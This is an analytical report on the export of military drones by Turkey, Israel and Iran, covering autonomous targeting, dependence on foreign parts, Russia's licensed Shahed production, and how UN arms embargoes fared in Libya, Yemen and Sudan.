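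Operators still made part of the decision by sending the drone to that particular petrol station, where the software was meant to pick out the propane tanks. Russia could argue that a person had chosen the specific target, which would put the attack outside the CCW experts' definition. That argument is weak if the software could attack any tank it recognised, because people had then chosen only a place and a class of object. Even so, the software had a much narrower choice of targets than it would if the drone were searching a front line for vehicles.

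The three people died because the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached the tanks, not because the software mistook them for something else. An operator watching the video might have steered clear of the building, but a person had also sent the experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

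The V2U and the Molniya show how little it takes to make an ordinary drone choose its own targets. Russia added software and a computer worth a few hundred dollars to a foam-and-plywood aircraft, and it has already put the same family of computers into an Iranian-designed one. A buyer with competent engineers could modify an imported drone in the same way without the seller's help. Neither the V2U nor the Molniya is a Turkish, Israeli or Iranian export, so these cases don't show that the three countries sell such weapons. Ukraine is working on the same capability, and its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that its forces are testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

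### Makers' claims and recovered hardware

Russian companies have also claimed much more autonomy than investigators later found. Kronshtadt, which makes a large drone called the Orion, has promoted AI-assisted control and coordinated swarms since 2021. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured Orions found many commercial American components but not the kind of computer that such functions usually need. CSIS found no evidence that the swarms ever reached the battlefield. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

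The Lancet is a less extreme example. Its maker, ZALA Aero, credits the improved version with hitting fast-moving targets, including Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator described an AI feature that takes over in the final approach, but said he switches it on himself, which is consistent with step 2.

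These cases are a reason for caution about the Turkish K2. Baykar says the K2 can work out its position by scanning the terrain, which is plausible because other drones already navigate this way. Soylu reports that it makes precision strikes with the help of a satellite data link. That link could let an operator choose or approve targets at long range, so it is not evidence of step 4 and may be evidence against it. Baykar also reported automatic target detection in its April 2026 demonstration. This would amount to step 3 if a person then approved the strike, but a company's own demonstration is weak evidence of how a weapon performs against an enemy that jams it and hides its vehicles.

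Claims can also understate a weapon's autonomy. The Molniya was regarded as a crude weapon with simple guidance, but within about two years of its first reported use, Russia was testing a version that chose its own targets. A software update may therefore make a description of a drone's autonomy out of date, even if it was accurate when the buyer signed the contract.

### What would settle the question

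Recovered software is the best evidence, as the Zaporizhzhia case showed. Investigators would want to know which types of object the program can recognise, whether it waits for a command before it attacks, and which settings the crew had loaded for that flight. The settings are essential for a weapon like the Kargu-2, which may have more than one operating mode. Such evidence will probably become harder to get, because a maker can encrypt the data, and a munition that works as intended destroys much of its own computer.

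A mission log could show whether a weapon chose its own target in a particular attack if it recorded when the software detected the target, when an operator approved it and when the weapon dived. A copy kept at the ground station would survive the explosion, but the army that carried out the attack would hold it. Radio recordings are more independent. They can show that a drone was silent in flight if someone had receivers in the right place at the time.

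Outsiders would need inspection rights to see most of this. A seller could demand access to software settings and logs as part of its end-use control, and a treaty could give inspectors similar powers. Turkey, for one, seems unlikely to agree. It gave the UN Panel little or no information about its arms deliveries to Libya, and in the CCW it has opposed any duty to share source code or training data. Without such access, investigators have to rely on the wreckage. A missing antenna is strong evidence that a V2U operated autonomously, but a Kargu-2 needs a radio for its manual mode, so finding one would not show which mode its crew had used.

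## How far do the exporters depend on foreign parts and designs?

Wreckage usually shows where a weapon's parts came from, though it is poor evidence of who chose the target. Drones from Turkey, Israel and Iran all contain foreign parts, and several of the three countries' best-known weapons began as another country's design. If a great power could withhold one of those parts, the exporters would be less free to sell than their customer lists suggest. The size of this constraint would depend on how soon they could find or make a replacement.

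### From a German anti-radar drone to an American copy of the Shahed

The Shahed-136 derives from the Drohne Anti-Radar, a West German drone for attacking radars. Over about four decades the design reached Israel, Iran, Russia and finally the United States, according to IISS and CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*.

| Step | What passed | What the new maker added |
|---|---|---|
| Drohne Anti-Radar to Harpy (Israel) | the design of a radar-hunting drone | production and later upgrades |
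| Harpy to Shahed-131 (Iran) | the airframe, through copying | satellite navigation and a copy of a British engine |
| Shahed-131 to Shahed-136 (Iran) | Iran's own design and experience | a larger frame and a stronger engine |
| Shahed-136 to Geran-2 (Russia) | kits, drawings, source code, equipment and training | Russian and Chinese parts, better antennas, new warheads |
| Shahed-136 to LUCAS (United States) | the airframe and the idea, through copying | American electronics and a satellite link |

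It is unclear how much of the Harpy came from German drawings and how much from Israeli engineers. In Iran, Shahed Aviation Industries had specialised in refurbishing helicopters before the Revolutionary Guards used it to develop drones. In the mid-2010s it copied the Harpy's airframe and added satellite navigation, while Iranian engineers copied the British AR731 rotary engine. It is not publicly known how they got hold of a Harpy.

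The ordinary Shahed-131 has no radar seeker, so it is less autonomous than the Israeli weapon, but it can hit any fixed target whose coordinates its crew knows. Iran then enlarged it into the Shahed-136, which weighs 200 kilograms instead of 135 and has a 50-horsepower engine derived from a German Limbach motor. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimates the larger drone's range at 2,500 kilometres, compared with 900 for the Shahed-131, though other estimates for the Shahed-136 are lower.

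Iran has also copied aircraft that crashed on its territory. The Shahed 123 is a copy of an Israeli Hermes 200, and its maker then enlarged it into the Shahed 129, Iran's first medium-altitude, long-endurance drone. An American RQ-170 that came down in 2011 inspired several smaller designs. Export controls could not have prevented this, because nobody had sold Iran the aircraft.

Great powers copy too. American forces used LUCAS against Iran in 2026, a little over four years after Iran unveiled the Shahed-136.

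### What Russia bought from Iran

Iran sold Russia the means to make the Shahed, so Russia didn't have to copy it. The most detailed account is *Airborne Axis*, by C4ADS, a research non-profit in Washington. It uses emails and documents that hackers took from the Iranian company Sahara Thunder and published in February 2024. C4ADS does not vouch for their accuracy, but it compared them with company records, ship and aircraft movements, and drone parts from Ukraine.

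The US Treasury describes Sahara Thunder as the main front company for the Iranian defence ministry's drone sales to Russia. The Russian party was Alabuga JSC, which runs a special economic zone in Tatarstan and belongs to the regional government. Engineers from Alabuga toured Iranian drone plants in November 2022, and the companies reached a deal during the visit. Russia wanted to make 2,400 Shahed-136s a year, with at least 90 per cent of the production at home, and 6,000 in all within two and a half years. Iran agreed to provide:

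- kits for 6,000 drones;
- drawings, technology and source code for parts that included the engine, the avionics, the warhead and the rocket that launches the drone;
- 300,000 hours of training in Iran and another 300,000 at Alabuga.

If those are hours per trainee, the training adds up to about 300 years of full-time work.

The contract price for the drones, technology and equipment was 108.5 billion roubles, then about $1.75 billion. Each kit cost $193,000, several times the $30,000 to $50,000 that Iran has quoted as its production cost. C4ADS thinks the kit price also covered some training and licences. Even with those included, 6,000 kits cost about $1.16 billion, so roughly a third of the total was for technology and equipment. Alabuga seems to have paid partly in gold and partly through an intermediary in a third country.

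Alabuga's managers returned to Iran in April 2023 for source code and further training. They also saw three other drones, including a jet-powered Shahed, and noted that the same assembly lines could easily produce them.

Wreckage from Ukraine is consistent with these records. The first Shaheds to appear there, in September 2022, were probably near-exact copies of Iran's own model, and the United States said their delivery breached UN restrictions. C4ADS found minor internal changes in the next series and much larger ones in the third. By mid-2025 Russia was making an estimated 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month, according to *Russia reportedly sending Iran drones for use against the US and Israel* (2026) in the Long War Journal, which is published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. That output is more than 13 times the rate in the contract.

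Iran's leverage over Russia, its most important drone customer, probably lasted less than two years. Lamson and Notte (2025), in *The Pendulum Swings Back*, think that Russia's reliance on Iran for the war may have peaked in late 2022 and 2023. From the autumn of 2023, Ukraine found more and more Russian-made parts in the drones, and Chinese companies supplied many of the other parts. Newer drones had a Chinese engine instead of the Iranian one, and a Chinese chip replaced one from the American company Xilinx in the antenna. Another Russian manufacturer began making the Garpia-A1, a similar drone that also has many Chinese parts.

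Lamson and Notte saw the jet-powered Shahed as a possible exception, because Russia might still need Iranian help with it. That need has probably shrunk as well, since Russia began using two newer jet-powered models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, in the war in 2026.

Russia still relies on Western and Chinese suppliers for drone parts, including the engine, fuel pump, navigation system and semiconductors, according to McAuliffe's *Russia's drone pipeline*. McAuliffe, a former assistant director of the CIA, adds that Iran almost certainly helps Russia obtain such parts. If so, Iran's experience of evading sanctions may have remained useful to Russia for longer than its drone designs did.

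### Drones flowing back to Iran

In March 2026 a Shahed drone hit the British air base at Akrotiri in Cyprus. It contained a Kometa-B, a Russian navigation unit that resists jamming, according to a Times report summarised in the Cyprus Mail's *Drone which hit Cyprus contained Russian technology* (2026). Ukraine had first found this unit in Russian drones in December 2025, so Russia was probably sending its improvements back to Iran within months.

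There is good evidence that Russia supplies Iran with drone parts. *Long Overlooked, Caspian Sea Provides Strategic Trade Route to Iran* (Kulish, MacFarquhar and Barnes, 2026) cites US officials who say that drone components travel by ship across the Caspian. *Russia helps Iran sharpen its sword* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) relays an NBC News report, based on a European government document, that the cargoes also include TNT, which Iran could use in drone warheads. However, *Is Putin's 'Caspian Express' A New Lifeline Between Russia And Iran?* (Raufoglu, 2026) notes that the contents of individual shipments are largely unknown and that the ships also carry grain.

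The evidence that Russia has sent Iran whole drones is weaker. In March the Financial Times cited Western intelligence assessments that a phased shipment of drones had begun, while European officials told the New York Times that Russia was still preparing one. The Akrotiri drone doesn't show that Russia sent whole drones, because its navigation unit could have reached Iran separately. An airframe that fell in Dubai is stronger evidence. It had Cyrillic writing on it, and Schwartz and colleagues think it probably came from the factory at Alabuga.

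Iran has also asked for the newer jet-powered models, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *New Russia-developed drones requested by Tehran during war with Israel, US*. The Geran-5 reaches 600 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of the original Geran. Nobody has confirmed that Iran received any.

Iran's position has changed a great deal since 2022, when Russia needed its help. Lamson and Notte had already expected the relationship to become more unequal after Israel damaged Iranian drone and missile factories in June 2025. Russia could now withhold the best versions of a weapon that Iran designed, but it has little reason to do so while the drones tie down American forces. The Middle East Institute's *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (2026) reports that Iran has also given Russian fibre-optic drone technology to armed groups it supports.

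### Why the Houthis could not do what Russia did

Iran shared drone designs with the Houthis too, but IISS finds that they managed to produce only simpler types, such as the Sammad, because they had less industrial capacity than Russia. The Houthis have used Shahed-136s against ships in the Red Sea, but these presumably came from Iran, at least as major assemblies.

Drone designs are much less useful to a buyer without factories, engineers and reliable suppliers. Russia had all three, and a government willing to build an industrial site to produce the Shahed. The Houthis can launch a Shahed without mastering its production, so Iran still has leverage over them that it has lost over Russia. Iran could reduce the supply of their better weapons, but not of the simple drones they make themselves.

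Well-funded projects can also fail. Saudi Arabia agreed in 2017 to host a Chinese drone factory, but according to IISS it seems never to have materialised. The Saqr-1, a large drone developed with help from a foreign partner and unveiled the same year, does not appear to have entered service. Turkey's customers may therefore depend on Turkish suppliers for longer than its announcements of joint production imply.

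### When Canada and the United States refused

Canada's refusal to supply Turkey is the clearest test of whether losing a foreign part can stop a drone maker. Turkey's TB2 drone relied on the MX-15D, a camera turret made by L3Harris Wescam, the Canadian subsidiary of an American company. The turret finds targets and marks them with a laser to guide the drone's munitions. Canada suspended the export permits in October 2020, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the turrets in Nagorno-Karabakh. It cancelled the permits in April 2021 after concluding that Turkey had broken its assurances about how the turrets would be used.

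By then Turkey had a substitute, the CATS turret from the Turkish company Aselsan. Baykar test-fired a munition from a TB2 carrying CATS in November 2020, about a month after the suspension. Aselsan had already been working on CATS for years, and a supplier without such a project under way would have needed much longer.

Canada kept its restrictions in place for more than three years, lifting them in January 2024 after Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO. The restrictions probably slowed Turkish drone exports for only months, if at all, because every first-time buyer of military drones in 2022 chose the TB2. Some of those aircraft may have carried Canadian turrets that Baykar already had in stock.

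The United States achieved more with Israel, although it did not control an essential part of the weapon. Israel had sold Harpys to China in the 1990s, and in 2004 China sent some back for work that the United States regarded as an upgrade. American officials feared that China would use them against radars in a war over Taiwan. Israel replied that the Harpy contained no American technology. The United States then suspended Israel from part of the F-35 fighter programme and limited other military cooperation.

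Israel returned the weapons in 2005 without upgrading them and agreed to consult the United States about sensitive exports. In 2007 it adopted a stricter export law. As far as is publicly known, it has not resumed major arms sales to China in the roughly two decades since it returned the weapons. But these restrictions came too late to keep the design from China, which later displayed a very similar weapon, the ASN-301.

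Canada withheld a drone part that Turkey could make for itself, whereas the United States threatened to cut off Israel's access to fighter aircraft and military cooperation that no other country could offer. A foreign government's leverage over drone exports may therefore depend less on the drone's parts than on what else the exporter needs from that government.

A foreign government can stop a sale by refusing to license a part that the exporter can't easily replace. Turkey agreed in 2018 to sell Pakistan 30 attack helicopters, but the United States withheld a licence for the engines. Turkey had no replacement ready, and Pakistan eventually dropped the order.

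### Engines and electronics

Drone engines range from small piston engines, which many companies make, to turboprops, which few can make, and this affects how easily their supply can be controlled. Iran's Mohajer 6 and Shahed 129 still fly on Austrian Rotax engines, which IISS says Iran obtains through illicit supply chains. The TB2 also has a Rotax engine. Because Rotax engines also power light civilian aircraft, many legitimate dealers and owners handle them, and suspicious orders are hard to spot. But for the Shahed-136, Iran makes its own version of a German engine.

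Turboprop engines have been a more effective barrier. Unlike Turkey and Israel, Iran does not yet produce and operate a turboprop drone, though it has been testing the Shahed 149. IISS also finds that limited access to good sensors holds back Iran's larger drones. Sanctions have done more to keep Iran from making a good equivalent of the Reaper than from making one-way attack Shaheds, which need neither a turboprop nor a high-quality camera.

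Turkey designed its Akıncı turboprop drone around Ukrainian engines. Replacing them would take much longer than replacing a camera turret that already had a domestic version.

Ordinary electronics are difficult to withhold, partly because even honest manufacturers often cannot trace them. *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, cites a survey of 200 companies in the American circuit-board industry, 44 per cent of which could not determine whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories. One common family of processors appears in civilian products, in small drones that meet American procurement rules and in Russia's Molniya. It comes from STMicroelectronics, a European company that has expanded production in China to keep costs down.

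Schwartz and colleagues report that many Russian-made Shaheds still rely on Western dual-use parts despite sanctions. Jetson computers, which are more specialised, have also reached Russia. Sanctions probably make such parts more expensive and deliveries less reliable. Russia's switch to a Chinese antenna chip suggests that sanctions also push manufacturers towards Chinese substitutes.

### China's hold on motors, magnets and sensors

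China is the strongest supplier for small electric drones. Tollast puts China's share of the world market in multirotor drones, including components, at about 80 per cent. China also produces around 90 per cent of the world's neodymium, a rare-earth metal used in the magnets of brushless motors. These magnets make a motor respond strongly and quickly to changes in current, which a small drone needs to manoeuvre.

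A hobbyist can assemble a motor. Allan Evans, who runs the American company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable price. Magnets without Chinese material exist, but one specialist said they would cost ten times as much. The price gap is smaller for electronics. A flight controller and speed controller that comply with American rules cost about $180 together, while a comparable Chinese set costs about $70.

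Thermal cameras depend on China for a different material, the germanium in their lenses. Both American and South Korean camera makers rely on Chinese supply. The US military has paid for research into lenses that need less germanium. The material matters for large drones as well as small ones, since an aircraft like the TB2 also needs a thermal camera to find targets at night.

China has already used this position in the war in Ukraine and in its rivalry with the United States. It withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio in December 2024, restricted germanium exports and limited Ukraine's access to magnets. Russia has had much easier access. In the first half of 2023, China's direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million, 72 times the value of those to Ukraine.

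Yet Ukraine still planned to acquire 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. It had bought parts through resellers in other countries and begun to assemble more components itself, and Tollast thinks Chinese restrictions may not threaten its production in the near term. Ukraine's experience is encouraging for other drone makers that China might cut off, but Chinese parts never stopped reaching Ukraine completely. Some were harder to get, and Ukrainian buyers of fibre-optic cable report that Russians outbid them even after a Chinese seller had accepted their offer.

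Tollast's study concerns small multirotor drones, so its figures apply only partly to the weapons that Turkey, Israel and Iran export. The Kargu-2, a quadcopter, is probably among the most dependent on foreign parts. The TB2 and the Shahed have piston engines and need far fewer motor magnets, but Ukrainian investigators have found Chinese cameras in Geran-2s.

### Which inputs are chokepoints?

An input is a chokepoint only if the exporter cannot do without it and cannot soon replace it. Most parts in a Shahed do not meet that standard, but several in a large armed drone do. The replacement times below are estimates from the cases above, and they assume that suppliers refuse together. An exporter can get around a single supplier's refusal much faster.

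| Input | Who could withhold it | How long a refusal might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Light piston engines and common chips | Western and Chinese suppliers | weeks or months, mainly as higher prices |
| Targeting cameras | mainly Western suppliers | months for Turkey, years for Iran |
| Turboprop engines | the few states whose companies make them | several years |
| Motor magnets and germanium | China | probably several years |
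| Fighter aircraft and military cooperation | the United States, in its dealings with Israel | about 20 years so far |

Turkey comes closest to selling outside great-power control. Canada, itself a middle power, barely slowed Turkey's drone exports by withholding parts, and slowing them substantially would require several engine and sensor suppliers to act together. Israel can sell mainly where the United States doesn't object. That still leaves it a large market, because American officials have worried far more about sales to China than about sales to most of Israel's other customers.

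Iran is the hardest case to judge. Western sanctions have limited its large drones for years without stopping the Shahed, and Iran's need for Russian and Chinese parts is growing. China could probably do the most damage to Iranian drone production because it also supplies substitutes for Western parts, but it is not known to have tried.

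## Have UN arms embargoes stopped deliveries?

UN arms embargoes have not kept Turkish drones out of Libya or Iranian drones out of Yemen. They have caught some smugglers and a few shipments, but governments that use their own ships and aircraft have mostly continued their deliveries. In law, an embargo is a much stronger tool than withholding an engine or a camera, because it makes the delivery illegal for every state, whoever made the parts.

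### How an embargo works

1. The Security Council decides on the embargo, usually under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of force. The decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.
2. All UN members must then stop arms from leaving their territory or travelling on their ships and aircraft. The ban normally extends to military training and technical help.
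3. A sanctions committee of the same fifteen states rules on exemptions and can put people and companies on a sanctions list. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.
4. A Panel of Experts investigates breaches. It can ask governments for shipping records, but it cannot compel an answer or seize anything.
5. Member states enforce the ban with their own customs officers, courts and navies.

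UN arms embargoes rely on national governments to enforce them. This works reasonably well against a private smuggler whom some government is willing to arrest, but when a government is the supplier, it is responsible for stopping its own shipment.

### Libya in 2019 and 2020

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on all of Libya in 2011, and it was still in force when Khalifa Haftar's forces attacked Tripoli in April 2019. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya called the embargo "totally ineffective" in its 2021 report. States backing the two sides ignored it, and because they controlled the whole supply chain, outsiders had trouble detecting or stopping their shipments.

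The Panel listed 25 transfers of weapons or training to the Tripoli government's forces. It held Turkey responsible for 21 of them, though it called Turkey's responsibility for one of these only "highly probable". They included six Hawk air-defence systems, Anka drones, the Kargu-2 and seven kinds of training. At least some of this was probably sold. In letters from 2019, Tripoli's interior ministry asked to transfer €70.4 million, and later €169 million, to the Turkish arms group SSTEK. The Panel was almost certain that the money was for military equipment.

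Haftar's side had more suppliers, and the Panel's list for it runs to 30 entries.

| Supplier to Haftar's side | Examples from the Panel's list |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Mirage fighters, mortar bombs, armoured vehicles |
| Russia | MiG-29 and Su-24 combat aircraft, a Pantsir air-defence system |
| Russian private military companies | armoured vehicles, anti-personnel mines |
| Jordan | infantry fighting vehicles, officer training |
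| Egypt | armoured personnel vehicles |
| Syria | training for attack-helicopter pilots |

The Emirates have repeatedly denied giving Haftar military support, as Dziadosz, McNicholas and K note in a Reuters investigation from April 2026.

The EU began a naval mission, Operation IRINI, in April 2020 to enforce the UN arms embargo on Libya at sea. The UN Security Council had authorised inspections of suspicious ships on the high seas off the Libyan coast. On 10 June, IRINI vessels tried three times to inspect the *Cirkin*, a Tanzanian-flagged cargo ship with a Turkish owner. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, three Turkish frigates stopped them, claiming the ship was under their protection. The *Cirkin* docked in Misrata the next day and unloaded in secret while the port was closed to all other commercial traffic. Turkey said the ship carried medical supplies, but the Panel listed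 its cargo as military vehicles.

European warships would have had to confront those of a NATO ally to go any further. IRINI had more success in September, when a German frigate boarded the *Royal Diamond 7*, a tanker taking jet fuel to Haftar's territory, and Greek authorities seized the fuel. In November a German team boarded the Turkish-flagged *Roseline A*, but left when Turkey objected as the flag state.

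### Turkey's defence

Turkey argues that it helped Libya's UN-recognised government at that government's request. The two signed a security and military cooperation agreement on 27 November 2019, and international law generally allows a government to invite foreign forces in. Turkey also calls IRINI biased, because inspections at sea affect Turkish cargo ships much more than the aircraft that supplied Haftar.

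Military operations against terrorism in Libya often had Tripoli's approval, and states could cite a 2015 resolution urging them to fight terrorism there. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya replied that the embargo took precedence because it was a binding decision under Article 41, while the resolution only urged states to act. The Panel also rejected the claim that Turkish training counted as "security or disarmament assistance", which is exempt from the embargo. It accepted that the exemption covered two companies advising Tripoli on organising its security sector.

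The Panel has the better legal argument. Tripoli's consent rebuts the charge that Turkey violated Libyan sovereignty, but the embargo covered arms for the government as well as its opponents. The 2019 agreement could not override the embargo, because Article 103 of the Charter puts members' Charter obligations above their other treaties. Turkey could have asked the sanctions committee for an exemption, but Russia sat on that committee and could have blocked the request. Russian fighters were supporting Haftar at the time.

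Turkey's complaint about fairness is stronger. If Turkey alone had obeyed the embargo, the recognised government would have had few ways to get aircraft, while its opponent had Emirati and Russian ones. This is a good reason to criticise how states enforced the embargo, but it does not make the Turkish deliveries lawful.

### Turkish drones on both sides

By 2026 the arms embargo on Libya had become "mostly symbolic", according to the UN Panel of Experts' *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (2026), which covers October 2024 to February 2026. Foreign governments were openly announcing military cooperation with armed forces in western and eastern Libya. Lester's *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) lists Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey as states that the Panel found in breach.

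The finding against Turkey concerned warships, not drones. A January 2025 resolution exempted military ships and aircraft that enter Libya temporarily for permitted purposes, as described in Libya Herald's *UN Security Council resolution 2769 updates Libya sanctions regime* (2025). Turkey told the Panel that its naval visits to the port of Khums protected its military advisers and trainers. The Panel replied that Turkey had two ships there permanently, and sometimes three, and that this fit neither Turkey's explanation nor the exemption.

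The Panel found that both sides were building "identical" underground drone facilities. Binnie, in *Libyan factions building matching UAV bunkers*, reports that work began at Mitiga in Tripoli in July 2023, at Misrata in March 2024 and at Haftar's Al Khadim base in October 2025. Each facility can hold 12 or 13 aircraft. The Panel said they were designed for Bayraktar drones but did not name the state building them, and nobody has publicly established who is responsible.

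Drones had already reached Al Khadim by then. Dziadosz and colleagues showed satellite images to three weapons experts, who thought an aircraft visible from late April 2025 was most likely a Chinese Feilong-1, a large surveillance and attack drone. Two smaller aircraft in an image from 17 December looked like TB2s. Other countries make similar drones, but ground control units with distinctive double antennas strongly suggested that these were TB2s. Reuters could not determine who had supplied any of them, and the Turkish and Chinese governments did not respond to its questions.

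The TB2s could have come from Turkey or from another owner, such as the Emirates. Turkey's relations with Haftar have improved greatly. Its intelligence chief met Haftar in Benghazi in August 2025, and Haftar's son Saddam visited Ankara three times that year. Turkey probably at least tolerated the transfer, since a TB2 operator normally needs Turkish training and spare parts. If so, its old defence would not apply, because Haftar's forces are not the recognised government. Turkey's defence ministry describes its contacts with them as a step towards a "unified Libya". The Council has allowed some training for that purpose, but it has not made a general exception for combat drones.

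According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, representatives of the rival camps of Tripoli and Haftar have also had an arrangement since 2022 to acquire equipment such as armoured vehicles jointly, so a foreign supplier can help one side without offending the other.

One such purchase got past IRINI in August 2025, even though the mission had stopped the ship in July. Inspectors opened six of the 332 containers on the *Aya 1*, which was sailing from the Emirates to Benghazi, and found 12 military vehicles. The ship went to a Greek port, where nobody searched it further. IRINI released it on 1 August on condition that it go to Tripoli, but it unloaded in Misrata and Benghazi. An EU spokesperson said the release complied with exemptions to the embargo, according to Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI* (2026). But the Panel found that the committee had approved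 no exemption and that at least 240 vehicles on board fell under the ban.

Russia too has criticised the embargo's loopholes, some of which it used itself in 2020. The Council met in August 2026 after drone strikes set a major Libyan refinery on fire, according to allAfrica's *Libya* (2026). Russia's envoy said drone use in the city of Zawiya exposed loopholes in the embargo, according to Al-Shorouk's *مندوب روسيا بمجلس الأمن* (2026).

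### Iran's drones for Russia

Whether Iran broke UN rules by arming Russia depends partly on the date of each delivery. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, replaced a complete ban on Iranian arms exports with restrictions that expired in stages.

| Period | UN rule on Iranian drone exports |
|---|---|
| 2007 to January 2016 | complete ban on arms exports |
| January 2016 to October 2020 | arms exports needed the Council's approval |
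| October 2020 to October 2023 | missile technology needed approval, including, on the Western reading, long-range drones |
| October 2023 to September 2025 | no general restriction, though the Yemen embargo still applied |
| since 28 September 2025 | complete ban again, which Iran and Russia do not recognise |

The first Shaheds appeared in Ukraine in September 2022, when only the rule on missile technology remained. That rule referred to a list based on the Missile Technology Control Regime's own, which includes complete drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres. The Shahed-136 can fly several times that far, so Britain, France, the United States and Ukraine argued that Iran and Russia had needed the Security Council's permission for the transfers.

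Iran replied that the rule covered only items that could help deliver nuclear weapons, and that its drones had no such purpose. It also said the restrictions on conventional arms had ended in 2020. Russia called the accusations baseless and said the drones it used were Russian-made. It also denied that UN staff had any authority to inspect wreckage in Ukraine. The wording of the resolution seems to favour the Western reading, since it covers everything on the list and adds any other items that could contribute to nuclear delivery.

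The nuclear deal had ended the Panel of Experts for Iran, so no panel could settle the question. The Security Council couldn't settle it either, because Russia, the alleged buyer, had a veto. By the time the rule expired in October 2023, Russia was already setting up its own production with Iranian help.

Britain, France and Germany began restoring the old UN sanctions on 28 August 2025 by declaring Iran in serious breach of the nuclear deal. Under resolution 2231, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia could not block them with a veto. The restored ban forbids Iran to export any arms and other states to buy them. It covers short-range drones as well as the Shahed, whether or not they could deliver a nuclear weapon. Other restored measures restrict supplies of heavy weapons and missile technology to Iran, which could make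 some Russian shipments of drones and parts there unlawful too.

Iran and Russia say the three European states had no right to restore the sanctions because those states had failed to keep their own side of the deal. Together with China, they declared that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025. Their position matters more for enforcement than for the law. States that accept the restored sanctions have better grounds to search Iranian cargo in their ports, but ships can cross the Caspian between Iran and Russia without stopping in a third country, so the governments most willing to search them have no chance to.

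### Yemen and Sudan

The Yemen embargo is narrower than the Libyan one. Since 2015 it has forbidden arms supplies to the Houthi leadership and those acting for it, but not to the Yemeni government or the Saudi-led coalition. In January 2018 the Panel of Experts on Yemen found that Iran had failed to prevent the supply of ballistic missiles and Qasef-1 drones to the Houthis. The panel therefore held Iran responsible without establishing that its government ordered each shipment. A month later Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have expressed concern about the finding.

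Iran denies arming the Houthis. It says it gives them political support and they make their own weapons. The Houthis do assemble some of their drones locally, but that doesn't explain the Iranian parts and missiles that patrols have repeatedly found at sea. In July 2025, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized what the US military described as more than 750 tons of Iranian weapons, including drone engines.

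Turkey sent frigates to protect its cargo bound for Tripoli, whereas shipments to the Houthis usually travel hidden in small boats. Secrecy lets Iran deny responsibility but leaves the cargo unprotected if a patrol finds it. The embargo on the Houthis probably hinders deliveries more than the embargo on Libya hindered deliveries to Tripoli.

In Sudan the UN embargo covers only Darfur, the western region where the paramilitary RSF is strongest. The Security Council banned arms for armed groups there in 2004 and extended the ban to the government's forces in 2005. A state that sells drones to the Sudanese army for use elsewhere in the country does not breach the embargo. The army needs the sanctions committee's permission to move weapons into Darfur, so using the same drones there would arguably be a breach. The embargo therefore leaves most sales of Turkish and Iranian drones to the army up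 to the seller, but anyone who arms the RSF in Darfur is breaking a binding ban.

Failures in Libya have weakened the Darfur embargo as well. Subul al-Salam, a militia linked to Haftar, helped supply the RSF with weapons, according to Middle East Eye's *Leaked UN report reveals Haftar family is smuggling oil and arms*. Much of this traffic passed through the southern town of Kufra. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya counted 239 cargo flights to Kufra's air base in 2025, up from 24 the year before. It also found that workers there fitted weapons to imported Toyota trucks, some for re-export to Sudan.

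### Delay, cost and exposure

An embargo that fails to stop deliveries can still make them slower, more expensive or more embarrassing. There is some evidence of each effect, mainly where the supplier was a private company or wanted to hide its involvement.

In June 2024 Italy seized parts for two Feilong-1 drones on their way from China to Benghazi. The shippers had declared them as wind-turbine equipment. China told the Panel that the parts seemed to come from a scrapped model used in emergency rescue, according to Dziadosz and colleagues. By late April 2025 a drone that was probably a Feilong-1 was at Al Khadim. If it replaced one of the seized drones, the seizure delayed delivery by about ten months. That delay would be useful during an offensive, but it made little difference to who eventually had the drone.

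In 2019, private military contractors planned to provide Haftar with attack helicopters and other support. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, Jordan suspended an auction of surplus helicopters after learning of parts of the plan. The contractors hurriedly bought other aircraft, but Haftar was unimpressed and threatened the managers. Twenty men fled to Malta in two boats and had to abandon one on the way. The embargo appears to have worked in this case, but Jordan was itself arming Haftar and may have had other reasons for stopping the sale.

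Experienced suppliers adapt more easily. Crews at Libyan ports paused unloading for the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph them, or unloaded at night. One Il-76 cargo aircraft had three operators and three national registrations in 18 months. Banks may be a bigger obstacle. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya thought Libya's defence ministry would have had trouble financing the *Aya 1* purchase in its own name, because banks check the ministry more closely than they check private companies. Private importers stood in for the ministry and presumably wanted a share of the money.

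The Panel publicly blamed Turkey in 2021 and again in 2026, with no obvious effect on Turkish policy. Businesspeople have more to lose from exposure. In its 2026 report, the Panel held three men personally responsible for breaches, including Ahmed Alushibe, who controlled the *Aya 1*. He denies wrongdoing. Il Foglio reports that he could face sanctions within months, and that his investments until recently included a feasibility study for a refinery with the Italian company Saipem. Sanctions could end such partnerships.

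The Panel considers interceptions rare, even when cargo passes through third countries. Spain stopped a ship in August 2025 and unloaded ten boats bound for Benghazi, eight of them fast interceptors or patrol boats. Malta had earlier seized 141 vehicles meant for Haftar's forces. Cargo flights between the Emirates and eastern Libya doubled to 458 over the period covered by the Panel's latest report.

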